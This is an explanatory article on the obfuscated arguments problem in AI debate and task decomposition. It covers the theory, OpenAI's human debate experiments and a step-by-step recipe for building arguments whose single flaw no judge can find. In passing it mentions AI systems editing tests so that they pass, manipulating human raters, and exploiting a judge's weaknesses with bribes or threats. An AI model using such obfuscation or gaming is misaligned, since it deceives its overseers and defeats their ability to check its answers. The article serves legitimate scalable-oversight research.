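# The Obfuscated Arguments Problem in AI Debate and Task Decomposition

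## What are debate and task decomposition, and what do they assume?

Debate and task decomposition are two approaches to scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot reliably judge unaided. In debate, two AI systems argue over an answer, and a weaker judge's verdict determines their rewards. In task decomposition, a person working with copies of an AI system splits a hard question into easier ones and combines the results into an answer. Researchers at the AI company OpenAI published influential versions of both in 2018. Both are attractive because a person can supervise a very long piece of reasoning while looking at only a small part of it. The obfuscated arguments problem is a major obstacle to doing so.

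Such schemes are needed because training an AI system requires some signal of how well it is doing. A program can supply that signal for some tasks, such as by scoring a finished game of Go. A person can supply it for others, such as by labelling an image or saying which of two robot backflips looks better. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) called other tasks "beyond human scale" in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. For example, nobody can reliably judge a transit system's design by looking at it, and waiting to see how it performs takes years. For such tasks, developers tend to reward something easier to measure, such as user satisfaction, and a capable AI may learn to manipulate people into giving high ratings.

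Milder forms of this are already familiar. Human raters can favour sycophantic answers, which *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) lists among the motives for debate. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, point to coding systems that edit the tests so that they always pass. Cost is also a problem, even where experts could judge the work. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, who drafted New York laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power. The legislators who voted for the laws did not notice. Before a law drafted by a language model could be trusted, expert lawyers would have to check the whole text, and their work would provide the training signal for only one example.

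### Iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, which trains a model on answers that a person could not have produced alone. The person breaks a question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the replies into an answer to the original question. The model then learns to predict that combined answer without the intermediate steps. In the next round the copies are a little better, so the person can give them harder subquestions, and the person and the copies together again outperform any single copy.

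For the transit system, the person might ask which of two designs is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. Cost splits into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Maintenance splits again, and so on down to questions that a person or an early model can answer. If all goes well, the final model approximates the answers of an exponentially large team of people.

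The key assumption is that a person can coordinate several copies of the model so that they do better than one copy. The 2018 experiments tested this only in a limited way, on five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the person. Training needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to that program per task, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples. These results are good evidence for the training loop but, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged, they don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

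### The debate game

Debate grew out of an attempt to understand amplification better. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The debaters train by playing against each other many times. After training, the developer can use a model's opening answer without running the debate.

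In one example, two debaters answer a question about where to go on holiday. The first proposes Alaska, and the second proposes Bali, which is warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of argument instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, such as beaches, prices and the weather in February. Each side picks the point where the other looks weakest, until one has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

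The proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues treated the claim as empirical and ran a first small test. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of games. Evidence with people is more recent and more modest, though *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

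A debate can also use recursion, which means choosing one disputed subclaim and continuing the debate on it alone. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a piece of software. One debater wrote the code, and the other claims that a certain function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The first debater traces the function step by step. The second debater disputes a single step, a call to a software library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second answers that the production system runs a different version of the library. A human judge can look up the version in a minute, without understanding the rest of the code.

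### Ten choices in place of 1,024 checks

Suppose a calculation takes 1,024 steps, the judge could check any one of them by hand, and the dishonest debater announces a false result. Both sides accept the starting values. Under Irving and colleagues' halving rule, the dishonest debater must also state the values reached after step 512. The honest debater then says which half is wrong, steps 1 to 512 or steps 513 to 1,024. The dishonest debater states the values at the midpoint of that half, the honest debater chooses again, and so on until one step is left for the judge to check.

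Suppose the only mistake is at step 700 and every later step follows correctly from it. The values stated for step 512 are right, so the honest debater picks the second half. The values stated for step 768 are wrong, so the dispute moves to steps 513–768. Eight more choices narrow it to 641–768, 641–704, 673–704, 689–704, 697–704, 697–700, 699–700 and finally step 700 alone, for ten choices in total. The judge takes the values after step 699, carries out step 700, and sees that the result differs from what the dishonest debater stated.

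Changing its claims during the debate does not help the dishonest debater. If the values it states for a midpoint are false, the first half contains an error, and if they are true, the second half does. The rule also protects a debater who has told the truth throughout, because the opponent will end at a correct step whichever halves it picks.

Without a debate, a judge would have to check all 1,024 steps to be sure of the result. Doubling the length of the calculation would add 1,024 checks but only one more choice, and a billion steps would need about thirty choices. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *Debate is efficient with your time*. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, then for every problem that debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

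Irving and colleagues pointed out that halving works only for deterministic calculations. If chance enters at each step, a dishonest debater can choose the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible while the final result is extremely unlikely.

### What the theory promises

The calculation is an example of a decomposition tree, in which a claim is split into subclaims and each subclaim is split again, down to leaves that a judge can check directly. A tree that splits every claim into *q* parts, *d* times over, has *q*<sup>*d*</sup> leaves. The halved calculation has *q* = 2 and *d* = 10, so it has 1,024 leaves. A debate follows one path from the top of the tree to one leaf. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, explained in an interview with Daniel Filan why one path can be evidence about the whole tree. She said that if an opponent who is playing well looks for a flawed leaf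 and ends at a sound one, the tree probably has no flawed leaf.

To prove results about such games, theorists model human judgment as an oracle, a device that answers any yes-or-no question and whose workings nobody can inspect. They use an oracle because nobody can write human judgment down as a program. They can then measure how much human judgment a debate requires by counting the judge's questions to the oracle. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the debaters may also question the oracle, but their questions represent predictions of what people would say, so they take up no human time.

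A good set of rules is both complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest debater defending a true claim can win, whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that a debater defending a false claim can be beaten, whatever that debater does. The rules need both properties because a judge could achieve soundness alone by rejecting every claim, or completeness alone by accepting every claim.

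The 2018 paper used an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, to describe how hard a question debate can settle. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length *n*, such as *n*³. For *n* = 100, that is a million steps. An exponential algorithm that takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps would need about 10<sup>30</sup>, which is out of reach. The analogy treats the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm *H*.

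If *H* answers questions alone, it can settle those in the class P, the problems solvable in polynomial time. If one AI system proposes an answer and *H* only checks it, the reach extends to NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. Each further turn of argument and reply can add more. After many turns, the first debater has a winning strategy on question *q* exactly when

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ ∀*x*₃ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) = 1.

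The formula means that there is an opening statement such that, for every reply, there is a further statement such that, for every further reply, and so on, the judge ends up accepting. When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question, formulas of this kind capture the class PSPACE, which contains every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns and counting the prime numbers below an enormous bound.

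This gives the theorem of Irving and colleagues that, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play by both debaters yields the right answer. Amplification corresponds to another standard description of PSPACE, as recursion of polynomial depth, so in theory the two schemes can solve a similar range of problems. Irving and colleagues called these results "analogies only" and did not expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE. The theorem gave them hope that the limit on trustworthy answers would be the models' ability and no longer the supervision.

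### Telling which half is wrong

At every turn of the halving game, the honest debater must be able to tell which half contains the error. If the calculation has 1,024 steps, a computer can easily do this by rerunning it and comparing the results. But suppose the dishonest debater gives a false count of the primes among all numbers of up to 200 binary digits. The judge only has to add and subtract a few totals and, at the end, test one number for primality. To make even the first choice, however, the honest debater must know how many primes lie in one half of the range, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 2<sup>100</sup> steps to count them.

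The 2018 theorem guarantees this ability by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computation, so they always know which half is wrong. Real systems have limited computation, which Li and colleagues call a serious obstacle because finding the flawed subproblem may take far more computation than creating the subproblems did. Irving and colleagues listed unlimited computation, along with a judge who never makes mistakes, among the idealisations that richer models should drop.

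*How to Avoid Debate* says that debate assumes equally able models, one of them truthful. Equal ability is not enough, because an honest debater can be as able as its opponent, know by some independent route that the result is false, and still have no idea where the mistake is. The debater then has to guess. In a calculation of 1,024 steps with one faulty step, ten guesses in a row lead to the fault with a probability of 1 in 1,024. The judge would have the same chance by checking one step at random, so debate saves the judge no work. People playing the debate game ran into this difficulty within two years of the proposal, and later theorems for debaters with limited computation have had to be limited to narrower classes of problems.

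In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano gave the name "obfuscated argument" to an argument that reaches a false conclusion through a flaw that neither debater can efficiently locate, though both know it exists. Such an argument has so many steps, and so few wrong ones, that checking a handful at random will almost certainly miss the flaw.

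## How did the problem come to light in debates between people?

Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments in December 2020, after about a year and a half of experiments at OpenAI in which people played every role in the debate game. Two people who understood a physics problem debated it, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, and a judge who knew little physics chose between them. The difference in knowledge represented the difference between a very capable AI system and the person supervising it.

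In *Writeup*, their report on the first half-year, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explained the idea with the example of a physicist whose pay depends on how good the answers look to a layperson. Such a physicist has little reason to make sure the answers are right. If some set of rules still got good answers from the physicist, developers could try similar rules on AI systems. If no rules did, AI systems with superhuman expertise would probably be hard to train too.

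### The questions and the judges

The team took its main questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles by L.C. Epstein. In one puzzle, an iceberg floats in each of three bathtubs filled to the brim. One iceberg contains an air bubble, another some unfrozen water, and the third a railway spike. The reader has to say what happens to the water level in each tub when the ice melts. According to forum user neorich in *icebergs in baths what happens to water level*, the book's answer is that the level falls in the tub with the spike and stays the same in the other two.

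Barnes and colleagues wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong, that debaters reliably got right, and that no single argument would settle. They had trouble with a question about slinkies, the coiled-spring toys. Videos showed what a slinky does, but nobody on the team could easily find a convincing explanation of why, so there was no reasoning for a debate to test.

At first, the debaters exchanged free-text messages of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to many online workers and compare their accuracy with what it was before they had read anything and after they had read a single explanation, right or wrong. The workers rushed, so the team brought in smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters for about an hour, but the debates still didn't work reliably.

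The team then gave up the statistical comparison and set a simpler target. Judges should find the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide, and participants should feel that dishonesty was a real handicap. From then on, the researchers mostly debated among themselves, looked for ways the dishonest side could win, changed the rules to stop them, and tried again. This found failures quickly but did not measure how often they happened.

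Barnes and Christiano later developed a screening test for outside judges. They required correct answers to all five critical-reasoning questions to keep out careless judges. They also required at least one wrong answer on physics questions much easier than the ones under debate, to keep out people who might have known the answer without the debaters' help.

### Evasion and misleading claims

In the free-text debates, the dishonest debater could often avoid the weak point of the argument. In one exchange about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater understood the question, but stalled by asking for an explanation and added a new question to change the subject. A layperson can't easily tell this from a fair request for clarification. Barnes argued in the 2021 interview with Filan that closer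 reading would not solve the problem. If two physicists each say the other has made a mistake, a listener who knows no physics has no way of choosing which mistake to look into.

The remedy was structured debate, and under the 2019 rules both sides simultaneously made two to four claims supporting their position, in no more than 250 characters, and then objected to each other's claims. The next round was about one disputed claim and the objection to it. The debate recursed in this way, and whoever won the last round won the whole debate. Both sides had to argue for their own position as well as against the other's, because the researchers had noticed that a debater who chose the framework for a problem gained an advantage.

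The new structure gave the dishonest debater another way to mislead, which was to suggest a false conclusion using claims that were each true. An honest debater who had to pick one claim to dispute would find nothing wrong with any of them. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a "meta-debate" question to each round about which answer was better, given everything both sides had said in that round. The honest debater could choose to continue the debate on that question and explain why the true claims did not support the conclusion.

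They also changed the rules so that the judge chose the better of two answers to a question instead of deciding whether a claim was true. "The king of France is bald" is neither clearly true nor clearly false, since France has no king, and many ordinary claims have a milder form of this problem.

### Cross-examination

Ambiguity was harder to deal with. In a debate about the iceberg with the air bubble, one side argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills over the edge. But "the iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice plus the air inside it. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but this does not imply that water spills. Water would spill if the combined displacement of the ice and air increased, but it does not increase.

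Whether the honest debater challenges the claim about displacement or the step from displacement to spilling, the dishonest debater can adopt the meaning that survives the challenge. Recursion makes this easier because the judge sees only a small piece of the argument. The honest debater could try to explain the switch, but Barnes and colleagues found that this did not work reliably in so few characters.

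Cross-examination keeps a dishonest debater from reinterpreting an earlier statement in whichever way is convenient. Whenever an AI debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater at that moment. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy hasn't seen the later debate, so it can't tailor its answer to the opponent's challenge.

Suppose the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the copy says the term means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If the copy says it means the ice and the air, the honest debater attacks the first part of the argument, since the air escapes and does not sink. If the copy's answers vary, the honest debater can ask the question several times and show the judge two conflicting answers. This questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up the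 judge's time only when a debater quotes from it.

The dishonest debater is then in much the same position as someone who had to write down the whole argument in advance. Barnes first tried to require that, but she told Filan it was hopeless because a debate can go in too many directions. The idea of questioning an earlier copy came from a conversation with Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory.

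Human debaters can't be copied, so the experiments needed substitutes for copies. In one version, a debater who received an unexpected answer could return the debate to the point where the disputed term first appeared and continue differently from there. This depended on good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back. In another version, each debater had a teammate who saw the debate only up to the disputed statement and then answered questions about it. This gave debaters a reason to leave their teammates clear notes on what they meant.

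A debater might also refuse to accept any of the meanings offered. Barnes and colleagues hoped the honest side could rephrase the question and, if necessary, quote the refusal to the judge as evidence of evasion. They thought some combination of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rule.

### Looping, probabilities and linked claims

Another question was who should choose where the debate goes next. If a randomly selected debater chooses each time, the dishonest one can return to the same question at every opportunity, and the debate may never reach anything the judge can understand. Barnes pointed out to Filan that a dishonest debater who can always force a draw does as much damage as one who can win, because a method that only produces draws is useless.

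Recursion payments deal with this by deducting a few points from a debater's score for choosing the next subject. After each round, both sides say whether they will give up the points. If only one will, that side chooses. If both will, one is picked at random to choose, and if neither will, the debate ends. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up points several times, reach the mistake, and gain more points than they lost. A dishonest debater whose opponent has made no mistake keeps losing points without finding one.

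Debaters also need to express uncertainty, but counting wins rewards them for exaggerating or hiding it. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the honest debater says so, while the dishonest debater says 99.99%. In 98 of 100 such cases, the claim turns out to be true and the dishonest debater's number looks better. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored debaters by how much evidence the outcome provided for one side's probabilities over the other's.

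With natural logarithms, the dishonest debater gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02 points, each time the claim is true and loses ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3 points, each time it is false. Over 100 such claims, the debater gains about 2 points and loses about 10.6. Debaters would be trained to get a high expected score, so their best policy would be to state the true probability.

The last of these fixes dealt with claims that depend on each other. An honest debater may know that two claims, A and B, can't both be true without knowing which is false. Giving each a probability of 50% does not express this, because two independent claims with those probabilities would both be true a quarter of the time. The rules therefore told debaters to assume, when answering each question, that their opponent's earlier answers were right. The honest debater could then give A a 50% chance, and B no chance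 if A is true. This let the debater say that the argument contained a mistake, but did not help them find it.

### A flaw nobody could point to

By August 2020, the rules were ready for outsiders to try to break. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes asked for people who were good at physics, argument and deception to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. Judges would have five minutes for the final round. Barnes expected honest debaters to win if they understood why their answer was right and had practised a little.

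The team already knew of one weakness. In a 2019 debate about whether water would squirt equally far from two pipes, Barnes played both sides. As the honest debater, she was confident that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates the pressure in a moving fluid to its speed, to argue that the pressure was higher in one pipe and that its water would go farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

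The perpetual motion argument might have persuaded a judge who compared the two cases as wholes. But Barnes and colleagues wanted debates to be decided by one small claim, because a layperson can't be trusted to weigh two large arguments in an unfamiliar field. Under their rules, the judge had to assume an argument was correct if the opposing debater could not show a flaw in it.

None of the later rules removed this weakness. Recursion payments, for example, help an honest debater who knows where the mistake is. But one who doesn't must pay to search at random and will probably lose the money, a penalty the rule was meant to impose on dishonest debaters. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an argument of this kind for every physics question they studied.

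One question was about a streetcar that coasts without friction around a large circular track and then switches to a smaller one. Its speed does not change, because the rails only push it sideways, which gives it no energy. In *Linear speed of car coasting on two tracks*, a forum thread about the same puzzle, riddle_me_phys explains that the wrong answer is tempting because a spinning skater turns faster after pulling in both arms, which suggests that the streetcar should speed up too. When the argument is this short, a physicist can identify the mistake. The skater's angular momentum, a measure of rotation around a point, stays the same around one fixed axis, but the two tracks can have different centres.

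A dishonest argument tree for the answer "It speeds up" makes the mistake much harder to identify. The tree begins with two subquestions, both answered "yes", and together these answers are supposed to imply that it speeds up. The argument fails if any answer does not follow from the ones beneath it, or if any dishonest answer is plainly worse than the honest one. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw in their trees except by checking every node, and at the early branches nobody could tell which half contained it. They built the trees with a general method that adds subclaims whose truth neither side can readily judge.

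They then compared these trees with honest ones to see whether the dishonest trees stood out as long and fragile. The honest trees were long too. The one for the streetcar had about 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. A physicist may reach the answer quickly by thinking about energy, but in a debate must either justify that shortcut to a layperson or give the whole argument without it.

The disagreements at the bottom of the honest tree were also very small. At most, one side gave an answer a probability of about 100% and the other 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect. This is because of the scoring rule: if the honest debater says 99.9% and the dishonest debater 96%, the honest answer has the better expected score only if the judge thinks the claim is at least 98.9% likely.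 Yet small doubts compound quickly. If an argument needs 30 independent steps and each has a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 29%.

An honest tree for the three icebergs had more than 20 nodes, and only one branch had reached the bottom. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one of those nodes, and would have had to rewrite that part to include gravity and buoyancy in both water and air. The air causes difficulty for people who try the puzzle. For example, neorich objected to the book's answer, arguing that the trapped air has weight, so the water level should fall slightly when it escapes. An honest debater may therefore have to settle a side issue like this before a layperson will accept a correct answer.

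So the judge sees much the same thing whether or not the argument is sound. One debater thinks the long argument is very unlikely to contain a mistake, and the other thinks a mistake is likely but can't find it.

### How strong the evidence is

Barnes and Christiano credited Geoffrey Irving and others with raising the theoretical problem of debaters' limited computation several years before these debates. The experiments showed that people arguing in ordinary language about puzzles from a popular physics book could often create the difficulty deliberately, and that the result was hard to distinguish from honest argument. Before then, it was possible to hope that the problem mattered only for special questions, such as finding the factors of an enormous number.

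This finding is qualitative and comes from a small group of skilled participants. Barnes and Christiano reported no win rates for obfuscated arguments, and they judged for themselves whether the flaws were hard to find. When a reader asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts, the reply was "Not systematically." Barnes told Filan that the team had thought up a number of these arguments and "eyeballed" them, but had not established the result in a way that other people should necessarily believe.

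The missing test matters a great deal because a fresh expert with a few hours might have found some of the flaws the team missed, and those arguments would then not have counted as obfuscated. Barnes also thought some of the mechanics arguments might look suspicious to someone who knew that reasoning about energy is usually simpler than reasoning about forces. She was more worried about fields such as quantum physics, where she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. An expert's suspicion also isn't enough to win a debate, because the expert still has to explain it to the judge.

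The experiments may have understated the problem. In free-text debates, obfuscated arguments were less obviously useful because the dishonest debater had easier tricks, and they became important once the new rules had blocked those tricks. Barnes and Christiano also suspected that people are not naturally very good at this strategy and that AI systems might be better at it. It would therefore not have been very reassuring if human debaters had failed to exploit it, and later researchers have looked for it in debates between language models.

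Researchers still need to repeat the human experiments on a proper scale. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists small trials with people, and work on how to design them, among the research it wants to see. It has also asked for a dataset of questions on which a dishonest debater could successfully use obfuscated arguments. Irving has expressed hope for both the trials and the dataset. Researchers could then give the arguments to experts who had no part in writing them and count the flaws those experts find.

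## How is an argument built so that nobody can find its flaw?

Barnes and Christiano described the general pattern shared by the arguments about streetcars and icebergs. Only a few steps are flawed, the argument is too large for any simple search, and neither debater knows where the flaws are. The honest debater can only reply that any given step has a small chance of being wrong.

An argument that lacks even one of these properties is much easier to beat. If it had many flawed steps, a few random checks would find one. If it had few steps, the judge could check them all. And an honest debater who knew where the flaw was could lead the judge to it, as in the halving game. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' more formal version, one debater splits a question into subquestions and answers them all. Exactly one answer is wrong, and finding it would take either debater an infeasible amount of computation.

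### Subclaims that could go either way

Barnes and Christiano's recipe starts with an answer that the debater has to defend, true or not. The debater looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim has to matter enough that anyone who wrongly accepted it could use it to support the answer, and it should sound like something an honest debater would claim. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.

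Suppose a dishonest debater has to defend the claim that a bridge is safe. Both debaters know it isn't, because a trustworthy simulation predicts a collapse without giving the cause. The dishonest debater claims that the main cables can carry the load, and that if they can, the bridge is safe. The first claim is false if the cables are too weak, and the second is false if the cables are fine but the foundations are faulty. The honest debater knows that one of the claims is false but can't tell which.

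Whichever claim the honest debater disputes, the dishonest debater defends it with a new subclaim. After many repetitions, the dishonest debater may be defending a claim that happens to be true. If not, they have collected many false claims that the rules allow them to assume, which makes a false answer easy to defend.

The 50% figure matters because it means the honest debater can only guess which of two claims is false. If the debater could tell 90% of the time, ten choices in a row would lead to the flaw with a probability of 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. At 50%, the probability is about 0.1%.

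### A tree with exactly one false leaf

Barnes and Christiano also gave a version in formal logic, where it is possible to prove how many leaves are false. Logicians write "A implies F" as A ⇒ F and count it as false only if A is true and F is false. Suppose the dishonest debater has to defend F, which is false. The debater picks a proposition A that has a 50% chance of being true and makes two claims:

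- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

If both were true, F would be true. To defend claim 1, the debater picks another 50% proposition, B, and to defend claim 2, a third one, C. This gives four leaves:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Suppose A is true. Leaves 1.1 and 1.2 both end in A, so they are true whatever B is. The mistake is in claim 2, because A is true and F is false. If C is true, leaf 2.1 is false because it leads from a true claim to a false one, and leaf 2.2 is true because it starts from a false claim. If C is false, leaf 2.1 is true and leaf 2.2 is false.

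Now suppose A is false. Then A ⇒ F is true, and leaves 2.1 and 2.2 are true because they both end in A ⇒ F. Leaf 1.1 is false if B is true, and leaf 1.2 is false if B is false.

| Case | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true, C true | true | true | **false** | true |
| A true, C false | true | true | true | **false** |
| A false, B true | **false** | true | true | true |
| A false, B false | true | **false** | true | true |

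Exactly one leaf is false in every case. If the three propositions are independent, each leaf has a 25% chance of being the false one.

With the claims that Barnes and Christiano chose, splitting a true claim always gives two true claims, and splitting a false claim gives one true and one false. The debater can therefore keep splitting claims to any depth, and the tree will still have only one false leaf. The seemingly simpler pair B and B ⇒ A would not guarantee this, because if A were true and B false, supporting A with that pair would put a false leaf in a part of the tree that had none.

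After ten levels, the tree has 1,024 leaves. A judge who checks 100 of them at random has about a 10% chance (100/1,024) of finding the false one. After twenty levels, the tree has more than a million leaves, and 100 checks would find the false one about once in 10,000 attempts. The dishonest debater never has to write out the whole tree, because a debate follows a single path. A twenty-level argument takes only twenty propositions, one for each round.

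Under the recipe, subclaims must also be relevant and sound honest. Nobody would mistake leaf 2.2 for ordinary reasoning, and if A were unrelated to F, a judge would wonder why one should imply the other.

### Hiding a prime factor

Another example uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes nobody has revealed. A computer can quickly show that such a number isn't prime without finding either factor. For example, if an odd number *N* is prime, dividing 2<sup>*N*−1</sup> by *N* leaves a remainder of 1. For *N* = 91, the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't show that its factors are 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues use in their version of the example, is a more reliable check of the same kind.

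The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. In Barnes and Christiano's version, the debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it, choosing X so that the two claims seem equally likely. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, the debater divides the whole range into several intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. If the opponent disputes an interval, the debater divides it into smaller ones and makes the same claim about each.

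The search only needs to cover numbers up to the square root, because a product of two different primes has exactly one of them below its square root. For RSA-2048, that leaves roughly 2<sup>1024</sup> numbers. An honest debater who could always tell which half contained the factor would find it, and so factor RSA-2048, after about 1,024 choices. Nobody knows how to do that, so the honest debater has to guess which half contains the factor, despite being certain that one exists.

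The example depends on factoring being hard, which mathematicians have never proved. According to the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026), RSA-2048 was still unbroken on 1 December 2026, and the public factoring record was 896 bits. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported progress against 1,024-bit keys but described keys of 2,048 bits or more as secure. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. If somebody learned to factor quickly, this example would fail, but the recipe would still work with other questions that neither debater can settle.

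Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this argument to succeed in a real debate, because it looks so different from the honest one. The honest debater presents a primality test and a proof that the test works, and might persuade the judge that checking such a proof is much easier than factoring an enormous number. If so, the opponent's failure to find a mistake in the proof is good evidence that it has none, while the honest debater's failure to find a factor is no evidence that there isn't one. A reader also asked why the judge couldn't just check every step of the honest proof, which is short enough for this to be realistic. Judges could also learn to reject arguments that list unsearchable intervals. Barnes and Christiano found the physics arguments more worrying because they had no such obvious feature.

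### Why the judge can't tell the two apart

The central difficulty is that a dishonest debater can attack a sound argument the same way an honest debater attacks an obfuscated one. If the honest debater gives a long argument for a true conclusion, and any single mistake would ruin the argument, the dishonest debater can reply that it must contain a mistake they can't find. In the factoring example, the honest proof relies on a lemma and on the claim that the lemma makes the test reliable. The dishonest debater can say that one of these must be wrong but that they don't know which, just as the honest debater says about the intervals.

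All the steps the judge checks in the sound argument are correct, compared with almost all in the obfuscated argument, and the judge can observe no other difference between them.

The judge therefore learns very little by checking some of the steps. Suppose an argument of 1,024 steps is, as far as the judge knows, equally likely to be sound or to contain one flaw. The judge checks 100 steps and finds them all correct. A sound argument would always pass these checks, but a flawed one would also pass 90% of the time. The judge's confidence that the argument is sound should rise only from 50% to about 53%. Reaching 95% would take about 970 checks.

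Li and colleagues proved that choosing the checks more cleverly does not solve this problem. Their theorem holds even when the checker sees the whole tree, has the help of an honest debater, can question the dishonest one, and can choose each check in light of earlier results. Suppose that all 1,024 leaves are true and that the checker may ask the human-judgment oracle 100 questions. At least one leaf then has at most a 100/1,024 chance of being checked. If that leaf is made false and nothing else changes, the checker observes exactly the same things unless it asks about that leaf, so its probability of accepting the argument changes by at most about 10 percentage points.

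The proof assumes that a checker can learn whether a leaf is true only by asking about it. A judge could do better if obfuscated arguments differed visibly from honest ones, or if the honest debater could show that any flaw in their own argument would have been easy to find. Barnes and Christiano gave three reasons why the honest debater might be unable to show this. The claim may be false, or it may be true without the debater knowing it. The debater may also know it from long experience, such as having seen many similar problems, but be unable to pass that experience on to the judge.

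### Signs that might give a dishonest argument away

Length doesn't reliably distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones, because the honest trees in the physics debates were long too. Experts often reach an answer using concepts that laypeople lack. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more answers than they could prove to that standard, in a reasonable time, through steps a layperson can check. A judge who distrusted long arguments would therefore reject much sound expert knowledge.

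Another possible sign is that the argument is conjunctive, meaning that it works only if all its steps are true. A single mistake is much harder to find in a conjunctive argument than in one that relies on the weight of the evidence. Li and colleagues compare conjunctive arguments with a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose a debater says that 66 of 99 papers support the claim. If the majority is actually against it, at least 17 of those 66 must be wrong, and checking one at random has about a 26% chance of finding a wrong one. If the debater says that only 50 support it, a single wrong paper could overturn the result, and the opponent may have to check all 50.

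Rejecting every conjunctive argument would exclude obfuscated ones, but also ordinary calculations and mathematical proofs. The honest physics arguments were fairly conjunctive too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept some of this loss in their rules for debate, which reject arguments, correct or false, when small errors in the subclaims could overturn the conclusion.

Obfuscated arguments and some honest ones also share an unnatural structure, because they do not follow the reasoning that led the debater to any belief. An honest argument has this structure when it has to replace a physicist's shortcuts with steps a layperson can follow. Barnes and Christiano expected the same of AI models. A model may have learned concepts that let it answer a question quickly but help little in finding errors in the long version that a person can follow. It would then be nearly as hard for the model to check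 its own honest argument as its opponent's.

One reader suggested the honest debater could start a separate debate about whether the opponent's argument was suspicious in this way. Barnes and Christiano agreed this was the obvious next step, but the expert's only reason for suspicion might be that a certain approach feels messy, which is hard to justify in a debate.

### Ambiguity, persuasion and stalling

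Obfuscation differs from the other tricks dishonest debaters use. The formal and factoring examples contain no ambiguous terms like "the iceberg", so cross-examination would not expose their flaws.

An obfuscated argument can mislead a judge who has no weaknesses for a debater to exploit. The judge may be right about every leaf they see and still accept a false conclusion, because the debate will almost certainly end at a true leaf. Persuasion, by contrast, relies on the judge's weaknesses. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, warned that a debater might find a "bug" in a human judge, or use bribes and threats, which can work even if the debater could never follow through on them.

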